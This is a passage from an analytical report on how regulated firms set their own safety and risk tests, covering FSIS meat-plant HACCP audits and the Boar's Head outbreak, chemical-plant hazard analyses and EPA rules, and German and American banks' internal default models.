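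*Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005), an audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, covered 36 plans at 15 plants and found deficiencies at nine of the plants, compared with 14 of 15 in the earlier audit. The auditors credited part of the improvement to food safety assessments, in which FSIS specialists spend up to several days on a plant's plans and practices.

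The two audits are only loosely comparable. The first covered bigger plants, and its auditors read more plans per plant, which gave them more chances to find a bad one. If every plan in both audits had been equally likely to be defective, reading only 36 plans would by itself have lowered the expected number of deficient plants from 14 to about 12. The remaining drop may reflect better plans, simpler plants or chance.

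Many of the defects at these plants seem to come from ignorance rather than concealment. Six plants left at least one step shown on their own flowcharts out of the hazard analysis, and a manager trying to hide a step would probably have left it off the flowchart too. An untrained contractor had written the plans for two plants. Inspectors had recorded only one violation for the content of a plan across all 15 plants in a year, and two inspectors admitted they had not read the plans since taking over their plants. At one plant where the inspector had documented nothing, a specialist found 13 HACCP deficiencies in one day.

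FSIS objected that 15 plants were less than 0.3% of the country's small and very small plants and could not represent them. The Inspector General answered that the auditors had also examined FSIS's own records on hundreds of plants, which showed the same problems.

### Orders to look again

FSIS can order a whole industry to reconsider the hazards it left off its lists. In late 1998, 101 people fell ill and 15 died, apparently after eating meat contaminated with *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that grows even in a refrigerator. The following May, FSIS told makers of ready-to-eat meat to reassess their plans. It said they should treat listeria as reasonably likely, especially if their plant had produced contaminated food or was not known to be free of the bacterium. But it did not require them to document the review. The Inspector General's auditors visited six ready-to-eat plants that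 year, and none had made testing of the plant or the final product a control point.

In November 2002 FSIS next ordered every plant that made raw beef products to reassess its plan for *E. coli* O157:H7 by 4 February 2003. This time specialists followed up. At three of the very small plants in the 2005 audit, their one-day visits included a check of the reassessment, and they found an *E. coli* deficiency at two. One of those two plants corrected all its faults, and the auditors later found nothing wrong with its plans.

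The order reopened the question but did not prescribe an answer. A month earlier, FSIS had published a notice describing how plants could use prerequisite programmes against *E. coli*, so a grinding plant could reassess its plan and again conclude that supplier certificates were enough. The government's position had softened. In January 1998 FSIS had declared that a HACCP plan could not rely on practices outside the plan, and in 2000 the Inspector General still considered it unacceptable to call a hazard unlikely because of a prerequisite programme. FSIS now accepts that reasoning if the plant has evidence that the programme works.

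### How much proof a plan needs

The quality of that evidence has been in dispute since the rule took effect. In the 2000 audit, seven plants had no scientific data on file to support some of their limits. One required the surface of beef to be no warmer than 45°F before boning, and another allowed 55°F. The second plant explained in its file that it could achieve 55°F and that its own tests had not shown excessive bacterial growth at or below that temperature. For pork sausage, one plant stopped grinding if the meat was warmer than 45°F, while another took no action until the meat passed 60°F.

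Poultry plants with similar processes had similar limits because FSIS had set specific temperatures for poultry. It had considered doing the same for raw beef and pork but never finished the work. The Inspector General recommended that FSIS supply maximum temperatures, but it declined, saying that each plant was responsible for identifying the temperatures it needed. Industry officials complained that scientific data were difficult and expensive to obtain, particularly for small plants. The spread in temperatures shows that similar plants could pass very different tests when each chose its own limit, though it does not prove that the lax limits were unsafe.

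The argument over proof lasted for years. Some plants had not kept the data from their first months under HACCP, and FSIS eventually gave large plants until January 2016, 18 years after the rule took effect for them, to assemble replacements. Smaller plants had until April 2016.

A plant still does not have to measure bacteria in its own products if it closely follows a sound study and can show that it meets the study's conditions. For example, a plant that relies on research into a cooking temperature must prove that its ovens reach that temperature, but not that the bacteria die. This saves small plants a lot of testing, and it is reasonable when the study matches the product. FSIS warns its inspectors about studies that do not match, such as research on apple cider used to support a treatment of beef.

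### One plan each quarter

Inspectors now have a regular task of reviewing hazard analyses, which they did not have at the time of the 2005 audit. Once a quarter, an inspector compares the flowchart in one of the plant's HACCP plans with what happens on the production floor, then goes through the hazard analysis step by step with an FSIS guide to common hazards. The plant must have a critical control point for every hazard it considers reasonably likely and must support every decision that a hazard is unlikely. The inspector also checks that the plant follows its prerequisite programmes, has its validation documents and has carried out its yearly reassessment.

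A plant with several HACCP plans has a different one reviewed each quarter, starting with slaughter. If it has five, about 15 months pass between reviews of the same plan. Plants that have no HACCP plan because they decided no hazard is reasonably likely still have their hazard analysis reviewed. But they don't have to do the yearly reassessment, and need to reconsider their analysis only when something changes.

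The task is well suited to catching gaps and deletions. An inspector at the grinding plant should notice a missing certificate or a new product that appears nowhere in the hazard analysis. FSIS also tells inspectors to pay particular attention to changes since the last review, and to check the plan again when a plant adds or removes a control point. The plant that cut its control points from six to one would now have to support that decision. Under FSIS's *Verifying an Establishment's Food Safety System* (2025), inspectors learn about such changes partly by asking managers about once a month whether anything has changed that could affect safety.

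A plan that was easy from the start is harder to catch. FSIS tells inspectors to consider what their findings show about the plant's whole food safety system, not just to note isolated violations. But it expects them only to identify "obvious cases of noncompliance" and other concerns that a specialist may need to investigate, not to decide whether the documents supporting a control point or a limit are adequate. An inspector with doubts takes them to a supervisor, who can ask for a specialist. The inspector at the grinding plant can confirm that every lot has a certificate, but would have to suspect the supplier's sampling before anyone with the right training looked at it.

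### Boar's Head

In July 2024, investigators traced a listeria outbreak to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 61 people in 19 states fell ill and ten of them died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat.

Cooking kills listeria, so the danger at such a plant comes afterwards, when the meat is exposed before packaging. In its hazard analysis, Boar's Head had judged this danger not reasonably likely, because cleaning and employee hygiene would control it. After people had died, FSIS concluded in its *Revision of the Notice of Suspension* (2024) that this judgement lacked support and that the HACCP plan was therefore inadequate. It based that conclusion on the contaminated liverwurst and the listeria inspectors had found on a pallet jack that moved among all the production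 lines. The company had no written plan to stop workers from carrying bacteria between the lines.

The government's own files already contained evidence against the company's reasoning. When FSIS (2024) opened its investigation, it reviewed the plant's records. Between 19 January and 18 July, inspectors had written 35 noncompliance records, which described meat residue on equipment, black mould, insects and dripping condensation. An in-depth assessment in September 2022 had found residue on surfaces that touch food, leaks and holes in the walls and floors, and a listeria monitoring plan that did not list every surface that touched food. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, points out in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* that the assessor ended with the words "No follow up visit is necessary".

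If a plant's only reason for calling listeria unlikely is that it keeps itself clean, every record of dirty equipment counts against its hazard analysis. FSIS had already instructed inspectors that repeated failures in a prerequisite programme undermine the hazard decision that the programme supports. At Jarratt, state inspectors working on behalf of FSIS had the plant clean up after each violation, but the plant's hazard decision stayed in place. The agency's early warning system did not flag the plant either. In the quarter before the investigation, 1.47% of the checks the system uses had found a violation, below the 2.49% that triggers a warning. The government's product samples had also been acceptable for six months.

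The Jarratt plan was defective. Its hazard analysis relied on sanitation alone, which made it an easy test for a plant with a poor sanitation record. The official reviews do not show that the plan had become easier over time. They do not compare earlier versions of the hazard analysis, and inspectors found similar conditions in 2022 and 2024.

The company's lawyers at Hogan Lovells (2024) defended the plan in a letter to Congress. A 2003 FSIS rule lets makers of ready-to-eat meat choose among three ways of controlling listeria, and the third relies on sanitation, backed by tests of surfaces that touch food. The lawyers wrote that FSIS knew Jarratt used this option, and that an estimated half or more of the deli meat industry used it too. By their account, Boar's Head wrote an ordinary plan that the regulator had long accepted. That weakens the case that the company deliberately chose an unusually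 easy test, but it also means many other plants may have the same weakness.

Other food makers have reasoned similarly under the FDA's similar rules. FDA (2022) objected when a maker of ready-to-eat salads judged contamination from the plant environment unlikely because it had no history of listeria on its food contact surfaces. Penn State Food Safety (2025) describes an FDA warning letter to another company, which had dismissed listeria as a hazard because of its sanitation procedures. The FDA found strains in the company's production area that matched those from patients.

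The industry's broader view is that HACCP has made food safer by letting each plant fit its controls to its own products. Boar's Head's lawyers pointed out that FSIS itself judged in 2015 that the flexible approach was protecting public health, after more than a decade of experience with the listeria rule. The critical audits also give this view some support. The Inspector General concluded in 2000 that plants were making progress towards science-based control. Companies that bought meat told the auditors that they routinely demanded more tests for bacteria than the government did.

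Any improvement is hard to attribute to the plans, because the 1996 rule also introduced the *Salmonella* standards and mandatory sanitation procedures. Either could have reduced contamination even if the hazard analyses were poor.

After the outbreak, FSIS gave priority to in-depth assessments of plants that rely on sanitation alone. Inspectors must now check every ready-to-eat plant each week for warning signs such as leaks, construction work and positive listeria tests, and consider whether repeated violations point to a deeper problem. However, the instructions FSIS issued in January 2025, the same month as its review of the outbreak, still allow a plant to cite its sanitation procedures to support a decision that a hazard is not reasonably likely to occur. Food Safety Magazine (2025) reported that FSIS lifted the suspension at Jarratt in July 2025 and that the company planned to reopen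 the plant.

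## Rating dangers and crediting safeguards: chemical plants

A food plant can drop a hazard from its plan by judging it unlikely. Engineers at a chemical plant usually have to record a hazard, but they then judge how much harm it could do, how often it could happen and how well the existing equipment protects against it. Those judgements largely decide whether the company has to spend money on controlling it.

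### Two federal rules

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which also protects people living nearby and covers about 11,500 facilities. For the most complex processes, the two agencies' accident prevention rules are nearly the same, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the programme. EPA also requires companies to prepare a worst-case scenario, coordinate with local emergency services and file a summary plan with the agency.

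Both rules require a process hazard analysis. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), the written analysis must cover past incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls on each hazard, and what would happen if those controls failed. It must also cover the location of buildings and equipment, and human factors, meaning how well the work suits the people who do it.

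The team must include at least one employee who knows the process and one person who knows the method of analysis. The company must update the analysis at least every five years and keep every version for as long as the process runs. An inspector could therefore compare successive versions for drift, though neither rule requires it.

Neither rule sets a pass mark. The company chooses its own rating scale and decides how unlikely an accident must be before it stops adding protection. It also selects the engineering standards for its equipment, which can include standards it wrote itself.

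### From a deviation to a rating

Many plants use a method called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, trace it to 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries met regularly for several months to examine the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time and asks how the flow, pressure, temperature or level could depart from the design. Guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" help the team avoid missing possibilities.

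For the factory's tank, "more level" means overfilling. The team might trace it to a gauge that sticks while the pump keeps running. Flammable liquid would then spill over the top, and the vapour could ignite near the control room. The team lists three safeguards: an alarm that prompts the operators to stop the pump, an automatic shut-off, and a wall around the tank to contain the spill. It rates the severity and likelihood of the accident and looks up the pair on the company's risk matrix, a grid that shows which combinations the company accepts. If the combination is unacceptable, the team recommends another safeguard, and management must adopt it or document why it did not.

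Vague wording can lower a severity rating. Miller and Lakhani write that many teams describe a consequence only as "potential overpressurization". A vessel may bulge but hold at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, but it will almost certainly rupture at 3.5 times the maximum. A team that uses the same phrase for both cases has no recorded basis for rating them differently.

### The arithmetic of safeguard credit

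Teams that want a number for likelihood often use layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often the first failure happens and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the gauge sticks once in ten years and each of the three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the safeguards are independent, the expected frequency of the accident is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year,

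or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose the alarm and the shut-off take their reading from the same sensor. If a faulty sensor is the only reason either of them fails, they always fail together, so they count as one safeguard. The last factor of 0.1 disappears, and the result is one accident in 1,000 years.

The accident rate nearly doubles even if the shared sensor causes only a tenth of each device's failures. The sensor then disables both devices 1% of the time, and they fail together by coincidence about another 0.8% of the time. The chance of losing both is therefore about 1.8%, instead of the 1% for devices that share nothing.

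| What is true of the tank | One accident in |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10 | 10,000 years |
| Two share a sensor that causes a tenth of their failures | 5,500 years |
| Two share a sensor that causes all their failures | 1,000 years |
| Three independent safeguards, each failing 2 times in 10 | 1,250 years |
| Three independent safeguards, but the gauge sticks every year | 1,000 years |

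If the company's target is one accident in 10,000 years, the tank passes only on the first line. A team that overlooks the shared sensor will approve a tank ten times as dangerous as the target allows, and the company saves the price of a second sensor. The fourth line shows drift. If the plant postpones maintenance until each safeguard fails twice as often, the accident becomes eight times as likely, but the analysis on file still gives the old figure.

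Some teams skip the multiplication. According to Miller and Lakhani, they often dismiss a severe scenario because it requires several independent failures at once, an argument known as "double jeopardy". But a broken safeguard can go unnoticed for months. If the gauge sticks once in ten years and the alarm is out of order a tenth of the time, the two failures coincide once in 100 years. A plant with 50 such pairs should expect this to happen once every two years.

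A plant's own accident record is of little use for correcting a bad rating. A tank that averages one accident every 1,000 years has a 97.5% chance of going 25 years without one, and a tank ten times safer has a 99.75% chance.

The accident record of a whole industry contains more information. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries in the 15 years after the standard appeared. With roughly 144 refineries in the country, that is about one per refinery every 60 years. The ratings could still be accurate, because a refinery with 170 separate accident scenarios, each rated at one in 10,000 years, would have an accident about that often on average. Checking this would require adding up the ratings from every refinery, but the plans that companies file with EPA are only summaries.

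### What inspectors and consultants found

The 36 releases killed 52 workers, and no other industry had as many such accidents. In June 2007 OSHA therefore began a special refinery inspection programme, which ran for four years and gave more weight to plants' practices than to their documents. Hazard analysis was among the areas inspectors cited most often.

One of the leading problems was that the refineries had no working system for acting on the safeguards their analysis teams recommended. Many of the recommendations still open were more than five years old, so they had probably outlasted at least one scheduled update. One team had asked for an evaluation of how a higher flow through a crude oil unit would affect its pressure relief system. While that request stayed open, nobody knew whether the old safeguards still suited the new conditions.

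Inspectors also found teams that had not considered whether an explosion could reach a control room, a break room or a car park. The same omission contributed to the deaths of 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, where the company had placed trailers for non-essential staff too close to a unit that exploded.

An industry standard cited by OSHA suggests that a refinery choose a credible release scenario for its buildings and keep it unless it can show that the scenario was unrealistic. A company that follows this could not switch to a milder explosion just because a building failed under the first one.

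Few teams had skipped human factors altogether, but many had missed specific problems. Operators at one refinery would have had to crawl across a pipe rack to reach a bypass valve. Elsewhere, emergency shut-off valves were located where using them would put people in danger. OSHA also concluded that many refineries relied too heavily on procedures and other administrative controls, which are more likely to fail in an emergency. In the arithmetic above, a team that gives a written instruction the same one-in-ten failure rate as an automatic device may be overrating the instruction.

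These citations are good evidence that the analyses were done poorly, but weak evidence that the teams were biased. Inspectors have no reason to cite an analysis for being too strict, so the citations would look one-sided even if the teams' errors were random. The open recommendations included cheap tasks, such as updating drawings, as well as ones that could lead to expensive changes, which suggests general neglect more than a policy of avoiding costs. The preference for procedures over equipment fits a cost motive better, since procedures are usually cheaper, but OSHA did not compare what refineries had saved. The findings also don't show that analyses were getting worse. OSHA later ran a similar campaign at chemical plants, and inspectors there also cited hazard analyses often.

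People assessing a plant's dangers often overlook start-up, shutdown and repairs, because it is natural to examine a process as it runs on an ordinary day. OSHA's 2007 instructions describe three recent refinery accidents, none during steady operation. The Texas City unit was starting up, and so was a crude oil unit in Bakersfield, California, where a worker died. At a refinery in New Mexico, maintenance workers were removing a pump. Three examples cannot show what share of accidents happen at such times. Consultants sometimes offer percentages, but these are estimates from people who also sell the additional studies.

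Miller and Lakhani, who work for a consulting firm, list ten common failings that experienced practitioners have learned to look for, but don't report how often each occurs. The list overlaps with OSHA's findings on human error and adds other failings, such as teams that discuss a past accident without recording it and teams that meet without any operators. To address double jeopardy, they recommend assuming that the accident has happened and asking what would detect it and limit the damage, even if nobody can name a likely cause.

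### The experts who were not on the team

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived, but some 15,000 people living nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine companies or write rules, published its early findings in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013).

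Sulphur compounds in hot crude oil had corroded the pipe from the inside. This type of corrosion is well known at refineries and can eat through steel with very little silicon up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The section that burst contained 0.01% silicon and had lost about 90% of its wall since 1976. A neighbouring elbow with 0.16% silicon was in much better condition.

Chevron measured the thickness of the line's steel at 24 places, none of them on the section that failed. The inspections were a real safeguard, but they made the pipe look safer than it was, because most of the useful data came from elbows and other fittings, which generally contain more silicon and corrode more slowly. Managers relied on these measurements when they turned down several recommendations to replace the line.

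Chevron's specialists had led the development of the industry's guidance on this type of corrosion. In 2009 they recommended that refineries inspect every component of high-risk carbon steel pipes, and they repeated the advice in 2010, but the Richmond refinery did not follow it. As early as 2002, the refinery's own inspectors had found accelerated corrosion in the section that later burst, but nobody added a permanent measuring point there or inspected the section again.

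The metallurgists and pipe inspectors with this knowledge did not take part in the unit's process hazard analysis. According to CSB's *Recommendation Response Evaluation* (2017), Chevron's American refineries had no formal method for including such damage in their analyses, and the result depended on whether a team member happened to know about it. CSB recommended that the company review the ways its pipes and equipment could deteriorate and use the reviews in its hazard analyses. In March 2017 CSB accepted Chevron's response and closed the recommendation.

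The analysis was defective, and the oil in the pipe also changed. CSB charted a rise in its sulphur content, which can speed up corrosion. Chevron's own manual warned that such changes "can creep up over time" until a system that once seemed safe fails. Managers continued to rely on measurements that did not show the plant was becoming more dangerous.

Chevron Richmond is stronger evidence of self-interest than OSHA's citations, because ignorance explains less of what the managers did. The company's experts gave them the advice in writing, and they repeatedly chose the cheaper course. Still, their measurements suggested that the pipe was sound. The choice also turned out badly for Chevron, whose crude oil unit was still out of service more than eight months after the fire. CSB, like Rasmussen, works backwards from accidents, so the case cannot show how often managers make this choice.

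### California's refinery rule

After the fire, the CSB recommended safer designs, documented reviews of corrosion and other damage, and thorough analysis of safeguards. California adopted all three in a separate rule for refineries that took effect in October 2017. The state kept the hazard analysis as the basis of regulation rather than switch to safety cases, in which a company must persuade the regulator that its operation is safe enough.

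Refineries must now review how the equipment in each process could corrode, crack or otherwise deteriorate, with help from an expert in such damage. The hazard analysis team must use the results. At Richmond, this would have told the people who rated the danger what the metallurgists knew.

For every scenario that could become a major incident, the refinery must also analyse how well its safeguards work, alone and together. The safeguards it counts must be independent of one another and of the failure that starts the accident. Failure rates must come from the refinery's own data or, if it has none, from industry data. So a team could not treat the tank's alarm and shut-off as independent if they shared a sensor, and it would need evidence for each one-in-ten figure.

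Refineries must also look for ways to remove a hazard before they settle for controlling it. A manager who rejects a recommendation as infeasible must explain why in writing, and cost alone is not enough. The federal standard already required companies to resolve recommendations in a timely manner, so OSHA could cite refineries for leaving them open. California's rule adds deadlines, although some work can wait until the refinery's next scheduled shutdown.

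The refinery still chooses the team and does the analysis, so much depends on whether state inspectors can challenge its assumptions. California has fewer than 20 refineries and serious accidents are rare, so it would take many years to tell from accident rates whether the rule works.

### EPA's search for safer technology

In 2024 EPA adopted a weaker version of the same approach nationwide. Refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most strictly regulated processes must add a safer technology and alternatives analysis to their hazard analysis. The team first considers inherently safer designs, such as using a less dangerous chemical or storing less of it. It also considers passive protections such as blast walls, active ones such as alarms, and procedures such as limiting how full a tank may be.

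Further duties apply to 662 facilities: plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical manufacturer, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride in a process called alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. They must assess whether safer designs are practicable and put in place at least one practicable passive measure, or something that protects equally well. They can no longer simply conclude that their existing safeguards are good enough. They have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

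In February 2026 EPA proposed to remove these requirements for existing processes. New processes would need only the initial analysis. The proposal would also relax third-party audits.

EPA's main argument is cost. It estimates that the measures would cost $168.7 million a year to put in place, while accidents at the affected plants caused an average of $277.6 million in damage a year from 2014 to 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% once the cost of the analyses is included. EPA knows of no data suggesting they would, although its damage figures leave out some harms that are hard to price. It adds that a new chemical or a redesigned process can create new dangers, and that owners know their plants best. It would rather demand safer technology case by case, through enforcement against plants with poor records.

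EPA also argues that most of these plants already manage their risks well, because about 72% of the 662 had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. This is weak evidence, because the group had 184 accidents in that period, and if all the plants had been equally dangerous and accidents had struck at random, about 76% would have had none.

The 662 plants in this group make up about 6% of regulated facilities but had 27% of the accidents with effects beyond the plant's fence. EPA points out that most of these accidents happened outside the group, but the group's rate per plant was about six times that of the rest. Some of that difference arises because a recent accident is one of the ways a plant enters the group.

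Evidence from the states has not settled whether the requirement reduces accidents. In 2019 EPA repealed an earlier version after finding that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules. In 2022 it decided that data from New Jersey, which has required such analyses for years, could not support a conclusion, because the relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year. The later reading is more convincing. In a state that averages one accident a year, a rule that halved the risk would cut the expected total over a decade from ten to five, but even without the rule, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer accidents.

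One of EPA's objections resembles Coglianese and Lazer's argument that firms investigate less thoroughly when the law makes them act on what they find. Replacing or modifying a hydrogen fluoride unit can cost $50 million to $900 million. EPA expects that some refineries would consider the expensive options less seriously if the analysis could require them to adopt one.

A much cheaper provision would also be dropped. Under the 2024 rule, companies must explain in the plans they file with EPA why they declined certain safety recommendations, such as those on natural hazards and the siting of buildings. EPA estimates that dropping these explanations would save about $130,000 a year nationwide. OSHA's citations cannot show whether companies reject expensive recommendations more often than cheap ones that address similar dangers, but an investigator with enough of these explanations could check.

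EPA (2026) extended the comment period to 11 May 2026. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, still described the change as a proposal on 24 September. Until EPA issues a final rule, companies have to prepare for the 2027 deadline without knowing whether it will still apply.

### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The Trump administration has asked Congress to eliminate CSB, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026). The spill happened on 26 May 2026, when a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. OSHA can cite a company for a missing or incomplete hazard analysis, but CSB's investigators also reconstruct who took part in it, what the company's experts knew and which advice managers refused. Without CSB, the public would have learned much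 less about the hazard analysis at Richmond.

CSB was still operating in November, when it renewed a warning about the lack of equipment for shutting off leaks from a distance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). OSHA's refinery inspectors had found emergency valves that workers could reach only by putting themselves in danger, and CSB has linked the lack of remote shut-offs to three disasters in 2019. CSB's recommendations to OSHA and EPA on remote shut-offs had been open for more than two years.

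## Setting the pass mark: banks that model their own risk

A chemical company that estimates an accident will happen once in 10,000 years will probably never learn whether it was right. But a large bank lends to thousands of firms, and some default every year, so an investigator can compare the bank's predictions with what happened. The pass mark for a bank is a minimum amount of capital, which is lower if the bank estimates that its risk is low.

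### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee, a group of officials from countries with major banking centres, agrees capital rules that each country then writes into its own law. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), treated almost all company loans alike. A bank that lent €100 without collateral needed €8 of capital, whether the borrower was sound or close to failure. Risky borrowers pay more interest, so the flat capital requirement encouraged banks to lend to them.

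Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks a choice of how to calculate their capital requirements. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating still needs €8 of capital per €100. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and enters it into the regulators' formula. With the formula's standard assumptions about the loan, €100 lent to a borrower with a 0.53% chance of default needs €6.10 of capital, while the same loan to a borrower with a 0.06% chance needs only €1.90. The requirement rises fastest at the lowest default probabilities, so cutting an estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves the most capital when the borrower is very safe.

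Banks base most of the estimate on the borrower's accounts, but they may also use judgements about factors such as the quality of the borrower's management. Loan officers can override the model's result, though supervisors may demand a new model if officers do so too often. An advanced version of the approach also lets the bank estimate how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

### German loans under two rules

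*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested these estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones adopted the internal approach, and they made about half of the loans.

The banks could not switch all at once because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time, which could take five years. In the meantime, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans and on the standard approach for others. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups because it still needed approval for the remaining models.

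| Year | Estimate sets capital: predicted defaults | Estimate sets capital: actual defaults | Standard approach: predicted defaults | Standard approach: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Where the estimates determined the capital requirement, the banks predicted too few defaults every year. The gap ranged from 0.3 percentage points in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008. Over the whole period, the banks predicted a default rate of 1.76%, and the actual rate was 2.59%. Where the estimates did not affect capital, the same banks predicted slightly too many defaults.

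The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had loans from two of these banks in the same year, one under each approach. A default probability describes the firm rather than the loan, so both banks were estimating the same number. The bank whose capital requirement depended on its estimate put the probability 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did.

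That bank also tended to charge the firm a higher interest rate, which is odd if it really thought the firm was safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that banks knew about the risk. This evidence is more limited because the register does not record interest rates. The researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 1,677 of roughly 50,000 observations in the comparison.

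### Larger errors where banks gained more

If banks were understating risk to save capital, their errors should be largest where doing so saved the most. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the internal approach into four equal groups by predicted risk. In the safest group, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, actual defaults were almost nine times the prediction (0.53% against 0.06%). They were 4.5 and 2.7 times the prediction in the next two groups, and only 1.2 times in the riskiest group.

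Banks that needed the savings more tended to give lower default estimates. For the same firm in the same year, a bank's estimate was about 2% lower for each percentage point by which its capital ratio was lower. Banks with the most capital predicted too many defaults, even under the internal approach. Estimates were also lower at banks that earned more of their income from interest, for which the rules on loans matter most. Larger banks can afford more specialists in reducing capital requirements, but they underestimated default somewhat less.

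Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

This is better evidence of bias than an audit can usually provide. An auditor who thinks a bank's assumptions are too low has to argue about what honest assumptions would have been. Behn and colleagues could compare the bank's estimates with actual defaults, and with another bank's estimate for the same firm that had no effect on capital. They could also see errors in both directions, whereas OSHA's refinery inspectors had no reason to cite an analysis for being too strict.

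The German data also help distinguish a test that was easy from the start from one that became easier. Among loans under the internal approach, those made in the year after the 2007 reform had a larger gap between actual and predicted defaults than those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such change. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the internal approach, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. This is evidence that the test became easier without any edit to the model. Banks could have caused this by leaving unfavourable judgements about new borrowers out of the inputs. The overall gap was smaller in 2012 than in 2008, so there is no sign that the problem kept getting worse.

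### Innocent explanations

Honest forecasters' surprise at the financial crisis probably doesn't explain the gap, because the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans, and the gap remained during the recovery.

Banks might also have moved the portfolios with the most flattering models first, but supervisors approved models with good records first, and the approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. The comparisons between safe and risky borrowers, and between banks with more and less capital, do not depend on the order in which portfolios moved.

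A more serious possibility is that competition favours optimistic errors. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of default, and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.6%, 1% and 1.4%. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and wins the business. The register then records only the 0.6% estimate. No bank is biased, but the recorded estimates are too low on average. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, although they think the interest rates are evidence against it as the main explanation.

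Loans under the advanced version, which gives banks more freedom, had lower capital requirements but higher losses than loans under the basic version. This suggests that rigid rules were not to blame. If the problem had been that supervisors made it hard for banks to correct an approved model, banks with more freedom should have done better.

Banks that adopted the internal approach had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended, whether or not their low estimates were deliberate. They also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks, which may have benefited some borrowers. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud or claim that the reform was harmful overall.

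### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

American data allow a similar comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the default estimates of 15 banks on shared loans of at least $20 million between 2010 and 2013. It measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

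Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to other banks' estimates. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by up to a third.

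Low risk estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so they are unlikely to be the reason these banks had little capital. The link between low capital and low estimates also held within individual banks over time, which makes it less likely that banks with little capital are simply more relaxed about risk. The link was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital also predicted the interest rates they charged less accurately, which suggests that those banks left out information they had.

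Plosser and Santos compare banks' estimates with one another rather than with actual defaults, so their results cannot show which bank was right. One of their tests found the most bias on risky loans, which they explained by saying that a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save the same amount of capital. Behn and colleagues found the most bias on safe loans and explained that each cut saves more capital there. Both explanations are reasonable, but if either pattern would fit the theory that banks lower their estimates to save capital, finding one of them is not strong support for it.

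Disagreement between banks does not by itself prove bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to differences in credit models and access to private information, as well as to incentives. The link with capital makes self-interest a better explanation than honest disagreement.

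### JPMorgan changes its model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss, described its findings in a letter to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

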